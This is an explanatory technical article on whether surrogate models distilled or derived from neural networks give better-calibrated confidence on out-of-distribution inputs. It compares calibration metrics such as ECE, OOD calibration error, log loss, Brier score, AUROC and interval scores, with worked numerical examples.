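# Do surrogate models distilled from neural networks give better-calibrated uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs?

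## Networks, surrogates and calibration

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of classes. People often treat the highest probability as the network's confidence and use it to decide when to accept the answer and when to ask a human. This is least safe on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose an engineer runs a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal, and someone accidentally includes a photograph of a house number. The network labels it "cat" with 97% probability. The engineer could keep using the network's answers but take the confidence from a second, simpler model derived from it. Researchers have proposed several such models. Whether any of them would do better on the house number depends partly on what "better" can mean for a picture with no animal in it.

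A surrogate is a model that an engineer derives from a trained network, called the source network, to use in its place or alongside it.

### Where the 97% comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1, and the softmax confidence is the largest $q_i$. The $q_i$ are positive and sum to 1 for any input, so a classifier of ten animals assigns a probability to each animal even when the image shows a house number. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, scaled by $T$. At $T = 1$, if the other nine classes tie, a logit for "cat" about 5.7 higher than theirs gives 97% confidence.

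Raising the temperature flattens the distribution. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives an example in which a network assigns three classes the probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. At a temperature of 3, the same logits give 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. The classes stay in the same order, but the gap between the two unlikely ones is easy to see.

### Distillation and fidelity

Distillation, the best-known way to derive a surrogate, trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) argues that much of what a teacher has learned is in the small probabilities it assigns to wrong classes. For example, a network may give a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times higher than its probability of being a carrot. The teacher's full distribution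 includes this information, which a plain label ("car") leaves out.

The student learns to match the teacher on a set of inputs called the transfer set. This can be the teacher's own training data, or unlabelled data, since the teacher supplies the targets. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the loss for one input as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$$

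$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\sum_j y_j \log \sigma_j(z_s), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -T^2 \sum_j \sigma_j(z_t/T)\,\log \sigma_j(z_s/T)$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the softmax probability of class $j$, $z_t$ and $z_s$ are the teacher's and student's logits, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The label term is ordinary supervised training. The distillation term reaches its minimum when the student's softened distribution equals the teacher's. Its gradients shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ undoes this, so that changing the temperature does not upset the balance between the two terms. At very high temperatures the distillation term comes close to penalising the squared difference between the two sets of logits (once each set has mean zero). At lower ones it pays much less attention to classes with very negative logits. After training, the student runs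 at a temperature of 1.

Two features of this loss matter for uncertainty. First, when $\alpha = 0$, as in Stanton and colleagues' main experiments, the loss doesn't include the correct labels, so the student learns only from the teacher. Second, the loss is a sum over the transfer set, so if that set holds only animal photographs, no term penalises whatever the student outputs for an image of a house number.

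Fidelity is how closely the outputs of a surrogate (the student) match those of its source network (the teacher) on a given set of inputs. Stanton and colleagues measure it in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which teacher and student rank the same class highest, and *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) still uses it. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_j p_j(\log p_j - \log q_j)$ for teacher probabilities $p$ and student probabilities $q$, compares the whole distributions. The choice matters here because top-1 agreement does not measure confidence. If "cat" is the top class for both, they count as agreeing even when the teacher gives it 97% and the student 40%.

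Agreement also rises with accuracy, even without distillation. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of test inputs. The 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70%.

A surrogate that matches the source network exactly on some set of inputs has the same calibration there, so high fidelity can either help or hurt the engineer. The engineer wants the surrogate to agree with the network on animal photographs, at least about which animal it is, but to disagree on the house number, since it can't improve on the 97% otherwise. A single fidelity figure, measured on ordinary test data, shows only whether the two models agree where the engineer wants them to.

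### Calibration belongs to a model and a distribution

A rain forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. For yes-or-no outcomes, Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define a predictor $p$ as perfectly calibrated under a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ if, for every value $v$ that it outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v] = v$$

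with the average running over inputs and outcomes from $\mathcal{D}$. So the distribution is part of the definition. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, likewise treats calibration as a property of the joint distribution of predictions and true states. "This network is well calibrated" is an unfinished sentence until someone adds "on these inputs".

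Suppose the animal classifier gives 97% confidence to 1,000 clean test photographs and is right on 970 of them, so its calibration on these is perfect. Suppose it also gives 97% confidence to 1,000 blurred photographs but is right on only 600, making it overconfident by 37 percentage points. Its accuracy on clean photographs places no limit on its accuracy on blurred ones. If blurred photographs make up 1% of the stream, overall accuracy at that confidence is 96.63%, so the overall calibration error is less than half a percentage point, which hides the overconfidence on blurred photographs. Gopalan and Hu raise the same worry about a disease predictor that is calibrated over all patients but wrong for a small group with an unusual medical history.

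Calibration is also easy to achieve if nothing else is required. Simeone and, separately, Gopalan and Hu point out that a forecast that ignores the input and always gives the average outcome is perfectly calibrated. For a classifier, that forecast is the class prior, the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common animals, a model that outputs 10% for every class on every photograph has no calibration error on data like its training data, but it cannot tell a cat from a fish. Two calibrated forecasters can also give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%, because each groups that day with a different set of days. These limitations are one reason to report a proper scoring rule alongside a calibration measure such as expected calibration error (ECE). A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the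 true probabilities.

### Inputs with a right answer and inputs without one

In-distribution inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. All other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), and they fall into two kinds that call for different behaviour. Under labelled shift, an input still has a correct answer among the ten classes, as a blurred photograph of a cat does. An unlabelled OOD input, such as the house number, has no correct answer among them.

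Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, use natural photographs to build tests of shift in which the labels still apply. For a cat-or-dog classifier, they treat 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds as familiar and keep 5 other dog breeds and 3 other cat breeds for testing only. They leave out pictures such as a pizza, to which neither label applies. They also note that the usual fix for overconfidence, dividing all logits by a single temperature, chooses that temperature on held-out data that resemble the training data. The temperature is therefore chosen without unfamiliar inputs, though the fix may still help on them.

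Under labelled shift, calibration has its ordinary meaning, so about 97% of the predictions made with 97% confidence should be right. On unlabelled OOD inputs, which belong to none of the model's classes, every prediction is wrong, so a calibrated model would need zero confidence. No ten-class model can meet that standard, because the highest of ten probabilities is always at least 10%, so these inputs need a different target.

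Dey, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, argue for the class prior. By Bayes' rule the probability of class $y$ given input $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{f_y(x)\,P(y)}{\sum_k f_k(x)\,P(k)}$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the density of inputs of class $y$ at $x$. Far from the training data, they reason, there is no evidence favouring any class, so all the densities are equal and cancel, and $P(y)$ remains. For ten equally common animals the target is 10% each, and "cat, 97%" misses it by 87 points. The average of that gap over many unlabelled inputs is the OOD calibration error (OCE). The equal-density step is an assumption. It seems right for a house number and less so for a fox, which looks more like a dog than like a fish even if "fox" isn't on the list.

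The same behavior can make a surrogate well calibrated on one kind of OOD input and poorly calibrated on the other. Suppose a surrogate falls back to the class prior whenever a picture looks unusual. On house numbers, its output matches the target exactly. On blurred animals, the source network in the invented example is right 60% of the time, so a surrogate that picks the same class as the network but gives it only 10% is underconfident by 50 points. A claim that a surrogate is "better calibrated out of distribution" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of input.

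### Uncertain about what?

The engineer wants to know how likely it is that the picture shows a cat. A surrogate fitted to a network's outputs may instead estimate how likely the source network is to output "cat", or what probability the network would assign to "cat".

People who build computer simulations have long had to separate uncertainty about a model's output from the model's error about the world. A detailed simulation of a reactor or a galaxy can be slow, so researchers fit a fast statistical stand-in, called an emulator, to a limited number of runs. The emulator's uncertainty is about what the simulator would output at settings nobody has tried. The simulator is also wrong about the world to some degree. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) called this model inadequacy and gave it a separate discrepancy term, as *Screening the Discrepancy Function of a Computer Model* (2021) explains. (In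 that field, "calibration" usually means tuning a simulator's parameters to observations, not calibrating probabilities.) The separate term is needed because the emulator's data come solely from the simulator, so "they are not directly related to the physical reality", as *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014) puts it.

*Model dispersion with PRISM* (2019) treats the emulator's variance and the model's discrepancy variance as separate terms in its sum of uncertainties. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) gives a simple test for telling them apart. Running the full model removes the uncertainty that comes from using a surrogate, but not the error due to missing physics.

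Here the source network corresponds to the simulator, and the true label corresponds to reality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs predicts for each of 100 blurred photographs that the network's probability for "cat" lies between 0.93 and 0.99, with 95% certainty. The network's output falls inside the interval for 95 of the photographs, so the surrogate's intervals are well calibrated as predictions of the network's output. But only 60 of the photographs show cats, so the network's probability of around 0.96 is too high by about 36 percentage points. Fitting the surrogate to more of the network's outputs would narrow the interval around 0.96 without reducing that error.

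A wide interval might still warn the engineer about an unfamiliar input. If the surrogate has never been fitted to anything like a house number, its interval for one may run from 0.2 to 0.99. But the width reflects distance from the transfer set. If the engineer adds a few thousand house numbers to that set, with the network's own outputs as targets, the interval may narrow to around 0.97, even though the picture still isn't a cat.

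The same issue is easier to miss with distilled students, because they output ordinary class probabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) separates three checks on a student's confidence: against the true labels, the teacher's top choice, and the teacher's own confidence. These checks can give different results even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a teacher gives each of a group of ambiguous pictures 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", 60% of them are cats, and the student copies the teacher exactly. The student is calibrated against the labels, and its confidence equals the teacher's. But the teacher's top choice is always "cat", so the student matches it 100% of the time at 60% confidence and looks badly underconfident on that check.

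### The candidates, and the reasons for hope

Surrogates differ a good deal in what they keep of the source network:

- A kernel density surrogate, as Dey and colleagues build it, keeps the regions into which the network divides the space of inputs and puts a bell-shaped density, fitted to the training points, in each region that contains any.
- A graphical model is a set of random variables whose links define one joint probability distribution, and Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, construct one that corresponds to a given network.
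- A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, usually one in which similar inputs have similar outputs, and Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, learn one from the behaviour of trained networks.
- A smaller network can learn from a larger one by distillation.
- A single network can also learn from an ensemble (several networks whose predictions the user combines) or from a Bayesian model, copying either the average prediction or the spread among the members as well.

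One hope is that surrogates will give probabilities with a definite meaning, though these could still be wrong. A standard network gives only a distribution over classes given the input, whereas a graphical model gives a joint distribution over all its variables, including hidden ones. Li and colleagues list improved calibration as a potential benefit of their graphical model because standard algorithms for such models can be applied to it.

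Distance from the data is the reason for hope that applies most directly to the house number. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that a broad class of networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, can become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. A bell-shaped density instead shrinks with distance. Dey and colleagues add a small constant to each class's density, so that far from the data the constants dominate and the output approaches the class prior. The benefit depends heavily on how the surrogate measures distance, because the measure must place a house number far from the animals.

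A surrogate can also make a network easier to inspect. People in science and engineering often study an opaque system through a simpler model of it, and Li and colleagues cite this as the inspiration for their Gaussian processes. An engineer who can see which training points a confidence of 40% is based on has some basis for questioning it. A small distilled network offers little of this insight. It normally ends in the same softmax as its teacher and has no built-in measure of distance, so any gain in its calibration has to come from the teacher's targets, the transfer set or the training itself.

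## Choosing what to measure on out-of-distribution inputs

To compare a surrogate's confidence with its source network's, an engineer needs a target, which is the confidence a good model would give on the same inputs. When the shifted inputs have labels, the target is the accuracy that the model being evaluated achieves at each level of confidence. The target therefore depends on the model as well as the inputs. A surrogate that misclassifies more inputs than the network does should also be less confident than the network.

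The target also depends on which shifted inputs the engineer pools together. Suppose a model is right on 80% of lightly blurred photographs and 40% of heavily blurred ones, with equal numbers of each. If it reports 60% confidence on every photograph, it is perfectly calibrated on the pool but off by 20 percentage points on each half, so calibration is worth reporting separately for each level of blur.

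No label the model can give a house number is correct, so the evaluator has to choose a target for such inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the common terms covariate shift, for changes that preserve the label, and semantic shift, for inputs from unseen classes, where the model "has no hope of reaching a correct label".

### A target for inputs with no right answer

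The usual choice is the class prior. Dey and colleagues justify this by assuming that, far from the training data, there is no evidence for one class over another.

One can accept that assumption and still object that the target is a convention. Counting the cats among blurred images that received a 60% forecast can show that the forecast was wrong, but no observation could show that 10% was the wrong probability of "cat" for a house number. Using the class prior amounts to pretending that someone assigns each house number a label drawn at random from the training set.

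Those proportions may only reflect how the photographs were collected. If 90% of them show dogs, a model that calls every house number a dog with 90% confidence meets the target exactly. If an engineer sends every prediction with confidence below 80% to a human reviewer, the reviewer would never see those house numbers.

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) instead trains towards the uniform distribution on OOD inputs and describes it as zero confidence. The two targets coincide when classes are equally common. Otherwise the uniform target is also arbitrary, because it depends on how the classes are divided. For example, splitting "dog" into 20 breeds turns ten equally common classes into 29. A uniform forecast then gives dogs 20/29, or 69%, in total, while the class prior still gives them 10%.

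Another option is to give OOD inputs a correct answer by treating them as an extra class. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) labels every OOD test input this way, turning a ten-class problem into an eleven-class one, so ordinary calibration error and log loss can be computed on in-distribution and OOD inputs together. The method trains without any OOD data. It takes the 5% of in-distribution validation inputs that look most unusual, relabels them as the extra class, and learns to convert a measure of unusualness into a logit for that class.

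Adding a "none of these" class gives a real frequency, but that frequency depends on the mix of inputs. If a model gives a group of odd-looking pictures a 50% chance of being "none of these", it is calibrated if half of them are house numbers, but not if a tenth are. A ten-class surrogate cannot assign a probability to the eleventh class, so any confidence it gives to a house number counts as error, and its log loss is infinite because it gives the right answer zero probability. The extra class therefore suits systems that can abstain explicitly. The class prior is workable for comparing two ten-class models, provided that whoever reports the comparison says that using it is a choice.

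### Expected calibration error

Under labelled shift, the standard measure is expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the $n$ test inputs into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\widehat{\text{ECE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of inputs in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ the share of them that the model gets right, and $\text{conf}_m$ their average confidence. The bins are there because two inputs hardly ever get exactly the same confidence, so accuracy at exactly 0.8731 is unobservable.

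*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that binning introduces two errors that push in opposite directions. One occurs because opposite gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel within a bin. If half the inputs in a bin have 81% confidence and 89% accuracy, and the other half have 89% confidence and 81% accuracy, both averages are 85%. The bin then contributes nothing to the measured calibration error, although every prediction in it is off by 8 points.

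Chance gaps, however, never cancel between bins, because the formula takes absolute values. If a bin holds 20 predictions, each with 80% confidence and an 80% chance of being right, the observed accuracy will still miss 80% by about 7 points on average. With 2,000 predictions, the average miss is about 0.7 points. This matters here because labelled OOD test sets are often small. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) finds that the upward bias is worse for better-calibrated models, so a small test set will tend to understate a real improvement.

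The choice of bins also matters. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) contrasts bins of equal width, some of which may hold almost no inputs, with bins that each hold the same number of inputs. A surrogate that lowers confidence on blurred photographs puts them in different bins than the network does, so with equal-width bins the two models' calibration estimates can have quite different amounts of noise on the same photographs.

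Better binning can't fully solve the problem of estimating ECE. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a known impossibility result for squared ECE. If a model's outputs cover some interval around a value $c$, then for any estimator there are distributions on which the average estimate is wrong by as much as $c(1-c)/2$, however large the sample. At $c = 0.5$ that is 0.125, which is the squared ECE of a model whose confidence is off by about 35 percentage points everywhere. In these distributions, true accuracy changes sharply between neighbouring confidences, so it is unavoidable to assume that accuracy varies somewhat smoothly with confidence.

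Their substitute, rankECE, needs no bins. For yes-or-no outcomes (here, whether the top class is right), sort the inputs by confidence and compute

$$\widehat{\text{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(Y_{(i)} - Z_{(i)}\bigr)\bigl(Y_{(i+1)} - Z_{(i+1)}\bigr)$$

where $Z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest confidence and $Y_{(i)}$ is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if not. Two neighbours have nearly the same confidence and so nearly the same true gap, but their luck is independent. Multiplying two independent noisy readings of the gap gives its square on average, whereas squaring a single reading would add the noise as well. On average rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. The shortfall is at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total up-and-down movement of the gap as confidence runs from 0 to 1. The basic version assumes no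 ties, which a surrogate that falls back to the class prior on many inputs will violate, so it needs the extended version that Chatterjee and Barber also give.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error by fitting a recalibrator, a function that maps the model's probabilities to better ones, on part of the test set and measuring how much it improves the loss on the rest. If the model is already calibrated, recalibration cannot improve the loss on average. An imperfect recalibrator misses some of the possible improvement, so the estimate is on average a lower bound on the calibration error, whereas binned ECE tends to overestimate it.

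To check this, they took the predictions of 176 two-class and 168 multi-class classifiers on tabular data and redrew the labels from a fitted model, so that they knew the true calibration error. With two classes, most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same points overestimated the ordinary absolute error on 69 to 98% of the draws, while the variants of V-ECE overestimated it on 13 to 34%. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five estimators compared, but it typically recovered only about 72% of the true absolute error and 30% of the squared error. Every test set had at least 915 inputs, so an engineer with 200 labelled blurred photographs should expect less accurate estimates.

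The method also separates overconfidence from underconfidence. This is useful for surrogates because an ECE of 0.2 can come from a network whose confidence is 20 points too high or a surrogate whose confidence is 20 points too low, and an engineer would probably treat these very differently.

### What a calibration error can't see

A forecaster who always gives the base rate is calibrated in principle. On a finite test set, this uninformative forecaster can even have a lower calibration error than one who knows the true probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which each event has its own true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Forecasting 0.5 every time gives an unbinned ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while forecasting every true probability exactly gives an ECE of at least 1/3. This happens because the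 exact forecasts all differ, so each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1.

More generally, they prove that replacing all of a model's forecasts with their average never increases the calibration error, whatever the outcomes, under any measure known before theirs. An engineer could therefore improve a surrogate's calibration score on a test set by giving every input the average forecast, which discards all information about individual inputs.

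Hartline and colleagues' own measure, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), avoids this. It splits the forecasts $r_t$ at a random threshold $q$ and compares total forecast with total outcome on each side:

$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\right)\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of forecasts, $y_t$ is the outcome (0 or 1) and $q$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Chance adds the same amount to the expected score whatever the forecasts are, so no forecaster expects to do better than by telling the truth. Using it on a classifier takes some care. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), applying a truthful two-class measure directly to a many-class model's top confidence loses the property, and the paper gives a corrected version.

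Truthful calibration measures remove the reward for hiding information, but they still measure only calibration. With enough data, a forecast that always gives the base rate and a perfect forecast both score close to zero, so distinguishing them requires a proper scoring rule.

### Average confidence on inputs without labels

ECE needs accuracy and accuracy needs labels, so evaluations on house numbers use other quantities. Mean maximum confidence is simply

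$$\text{MMC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_y q_y(x_i)$$

with $q_y(x_i)$ the model's probability for class $y$. People usually read a lower MMC on OOD inputs as better, though the formula contains no target. On its own it can't distinguish a surrogate that has become cautious about house numbers from one that has become cautious about everything, so it needs the MMC on ordinary photographs beside it. The average also hides the spread. If a model gives half the house numbers 100% and the other half 10%, its MMC is 0.55, the same as that of a model that gives them all 55%. Only one of these would let half the house numbers through as certain.

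OOD calibration error, which Dey and colleagues introduced, puts the target in:

$$\text{OCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Bigl|\max_y q_y(x_i) - \max_y P(y)\Bigr|$$

The highest of $K$ class probabilities is always at least $1/K$, so when all classes are equally common, OCE equals MMC minus $1/K$ and the two metrics rank models identically. When the classes are unequal, the rankings can differ because OCE also penalises a model for being less confident than the largest class prior.

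OCE does not depend on which class the model gives the highest probability. Suppose 60% of the training photographs are dogs and 40% are cats, and a model gives every image of a house number a 60% probability of being a cat. Its OCE is zero, although it has swapped the prior probabilities of the two classes. A measure that compared the whole predicted distribution with the prior, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence used for fidelity, would detect the swap.

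Both numbers also depend heavily on the choice of OOD inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* reports a digit classifier trained partly on noise images with a uniform target. Its MMC was 0.100 on noise of the same sort and 0.787 on handwritten letters, so testing only on noise would have suggested that the problem was solved.

### Log loss and the Brier score

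Under labelled shift, a proper scoring rule rewards calibration and information together. The two standard ones are

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log q_{y_i}(x_i), \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^K \bigl(q_j(x_i)-\mathbb{1}[y_i=j]\bigr)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the true class, the logarithm is natural, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Some papers divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which makes scores look ten times better with ten classes.

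Log loss depends only on the probability of the true class, and it has no upper limit. If a model gives a blurred cat a one-in-a-million chance of being a cat, its log loss on that image is 13.8, as much as the total for six inputs on which another model gives every class 10%. A few such cases can determine which model scores better. This sensitivity is useful when a confident mistake would be a disaster, but it can be a flaw in other uses. The Brier score never exceeds 2 per input, so it is steadier on small samples, but it barely distinguishes a true-class probability of 0.01 from one of 0.000001.

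Either score splits exactly into two parts. Let $C$ be the true class frequencies among all the inputs that receive the same forecast $q$. Then, in expectation,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q - C\rVert^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_j C_j(1-C_j)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration part measures the gap between the model's forecasts and how often the outcomes occur when it makes those forecasts. The refinement part is the loss that would remain after replacing each forecast with the corresponding outcome frequencies. It is small when the model sorts inputs into groups whose answers are nearly certain. For log loss, the calibration part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $C$, and the refinement part is the entropy of $C$.

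Recalibration with a one-to-one function, such as a change of temperature, leaves the groups unchanged, so it can change only the calibration part. A surrogate that regroups the inputs can change both parts. The split therefore shows whether a surrogate's worse score comes from badly stated probabilities, which recalibration can often fix, or from lost information, which it can't. But estimating the split involves all the difficulties of estimating calibration error. The total score needs no bins or smoothness assumptions, so it is the safer number to report first.

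### One pair of models, two verdicts

Suppose a task has ten equally common classes. On every OOD input, the source network assigns a probability of 0.85 to its top class and splits the remaining 0.15 evenly among the other nine, or 1/60 each, while the surrogate assigns 0.1 to every class.

On house numbers the network's OCE is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 and the surrogate's is 0. Now give both models blurred animals on which the network is right 70% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other classes. The network's log loss is

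$$-0.7\ln 0.85 - 0.3 \ln\tfrac{1}{60} \approx 0.11 + 1.23 = 1.34$$

and the surrogate's is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ on every input.

| | Source network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers: OCE | 0.75 | 0 |
| Blurred animals: log loss | 1.34 | 2.30 |
| – calibration part | 0.07 | 0 |
| – refinement part | 1.27 | 2.30 |
| Blurred animals: Brier score | 0.525 | 0.900 |
| – calibration part | 0.025 | 0 |
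| – refinement part | 0.500 | 0.900 |

The comparison now favors the network instead. The network is overconfident by 15 points on the blurred animals, but its predictions contain a great deal of information about them that the surrogate's predictions lack. Recalibrating the network to 70% confidence would lower its log loss to 1.27, a far smaller change than the gap between the two models.

If the network is right with probability $a$, its log loss is $4.09 - 3.93a$. This is higher than the surrogate's 2.30 only when $a$ is below about 46%, so the surrogate is the better choice only when the blur is heavy enough to push the network's accuracy below that level. With the Brier score, the threshold is 47.5%.

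The house numbers fit on the same line if we take the class prior as the target, which amounts to assuming that the network's answer is "right" 10% of the time. The network's log loss is then 3.70, against the surrogate's 2.30. Under this assumption, the surrogate has the lower log loss on a mixture of house numbers and these blurred animals when house numbers make up more than about 41% of it. When a paper pools several OOD sets into one average, the choice of sets therefore partly determines the result.

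In this example, a tiny change in the surrogate's predictions can move its ECE from 0 to 0.60. The surrogate has a ten-way tie for its top class. If the software always picks the first class on the list, it is right 10% of the time at 10% confidence, and its ECE on the blurred animals is 0. If the surrogate instead gives the network's top class 0.1001, it is right 70% of the time at 10% confidence, and its ECE is 0.60. The Brier score stays at 0.90 to two decimals, but its two components change from 0 and 0.90 to 0.40 and 0.50, because the predictions now reveal the network's top class. Hartline and colleagues mention in passing that ECE is not a continuous function of the predictions. Surrogates that fall back to the class prior are at one of these discontinuities.

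### Good detection without calibration

Many papers evaluate OOD behaviour as a detection problem. They flag inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold and report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD input, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Papers often also report FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

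AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all the confidences, or applying any other increasing function, leaves it unchanged. If a network gives every animal photograph 99% confidence and every house number 97%, its AUROC is 1 but its OCE is 0.87.

This happens with real networks. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, a digit classifier with ordinary training separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.998 and an FPR@95 of 0.000. Yet its average confidence on the noise was 0.463, where a uniform output would give 0.10. After training with noise images, the average confidence fell to 0.100, while the AUROC, which had almost no room to improve, rose to 1.000.

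The same experiments include two networks that average confidence and AUROC rank in opposite orders. The digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.821 on handwritten letters and an AUROC of 0.883. A network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, had an average confidence of 0.570 on house numbers and an AUROC of 0.710. The CIFAR-100 network was less confident on its OOD inputs but worse at detecting them, because it was also unsure about many CIFAR-100 photographs, on which its average confidence was 0.751.

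Dey and colleagues liken detection to classification and calibration to regression, the harder task. They add that a well-calibrated model can perform detection, which is true only with qualifications. A model that outputs the class prior for every input is calibrated in-distribution and has an OCE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Dey and colleagues mean a stricter standard, in which the model gives the true class probabilities near the data and the prior elsewhere. Even such a model would give "dog" a probability of 50% for an ambiguous picture of a cat or dog. If half the training photographs are dogs, it would give the same probability for a house number, so its output would not distinguish the two images.

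Li and colleagues similarly argue that, in detection generally, uncertainty about which label is right differs from uncertainty about whether any label applies. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect images of dogs by how far the network's internal features for them lay from those for the training images, which gave an AUROC of 0.537. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the network had few of them. A surrogate that measures distance in the source network's features may inherit the same weakness.

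AUROC is the right measure for an engineer who only wants to send unusual images to a human, and OCE is irrelevant to that task. But if the engineer multiplies the predicted probability by the cost of a mistake, the probability itself has to be accurate. A high AUROC is not evidence that a surrogate is better calibrated.

### Intervals and distributions for numerical predictions

When the model predicts a number, such as an animal's weight, its uncertainty is usually expressed as an interval or a full distribution. OOD inputs more often have a true answer here, since even an animal from outside the training set has a weight. Testing calibration requires measuring that actual weight, because checking whether an interval contains the source network's output only tests how well the surrogate emulates the network.

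Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. For 90% intervals it should be 90%. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022) pairs calibration with sharpness, which means the intervals should also be narrow.

Coverage averages over inputs, so errors can cancel. *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* (Jung, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose model is overconfident in fog and underconfident in clear weather. If its 90% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time in fog and 100% of the time in clear weather, and the two are equally common, overall coverage is exactly 90%. Fog is the OOD case here, so an engineer who checked only overall coverage would miss the model's overconfidence on OOD inputs. Conformal prediction, a popular method for building intervals, guarantees only this average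 coverage in its standard form. *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (Glaser, Widmann and colleagues, 2023) bases a statistical test on a stricter definition, which requires the outcomes to follow the forecast distribution among all inputs that received the same forecast.

Papers on surrogates often show that the intervals widen away from the training data and count this as success. Some widening is desirable, but rewarding width alone would give the best score to an interval from minus infinity to infinity, which also has 100% coverage. Rewarding narrowness alone would give the best score to a single point.

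The interval score combines width with misses. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$ and a true value $y$, it is

$$S_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

and lower is better. It equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of two check scores, the proper loss for a single quantile that Kuleshov and Deshpande use, taken at the interval's two ends. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and each unit of a miss costs 20.

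Suppose an animal weighs 12 kg. An interval from 8 to 10 has a width of 2 and misses by 2, so it scores 2 + 20 × 2 = 42. An interval from 0 to 20 scores 20, one from 9 to 13 scores 4, and one from −1,000 to 1,000 scores 2,000. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident first interval does worse than the vague second one, and the widest does worst. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the score on every input and subtracts 20 times as much on each input whose true value lies above it. This lowers the average score only while more than 5% of true values lie above the upper end. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so a calibrated 90% interval, with 5% of true values on each side, gets the best expected score.

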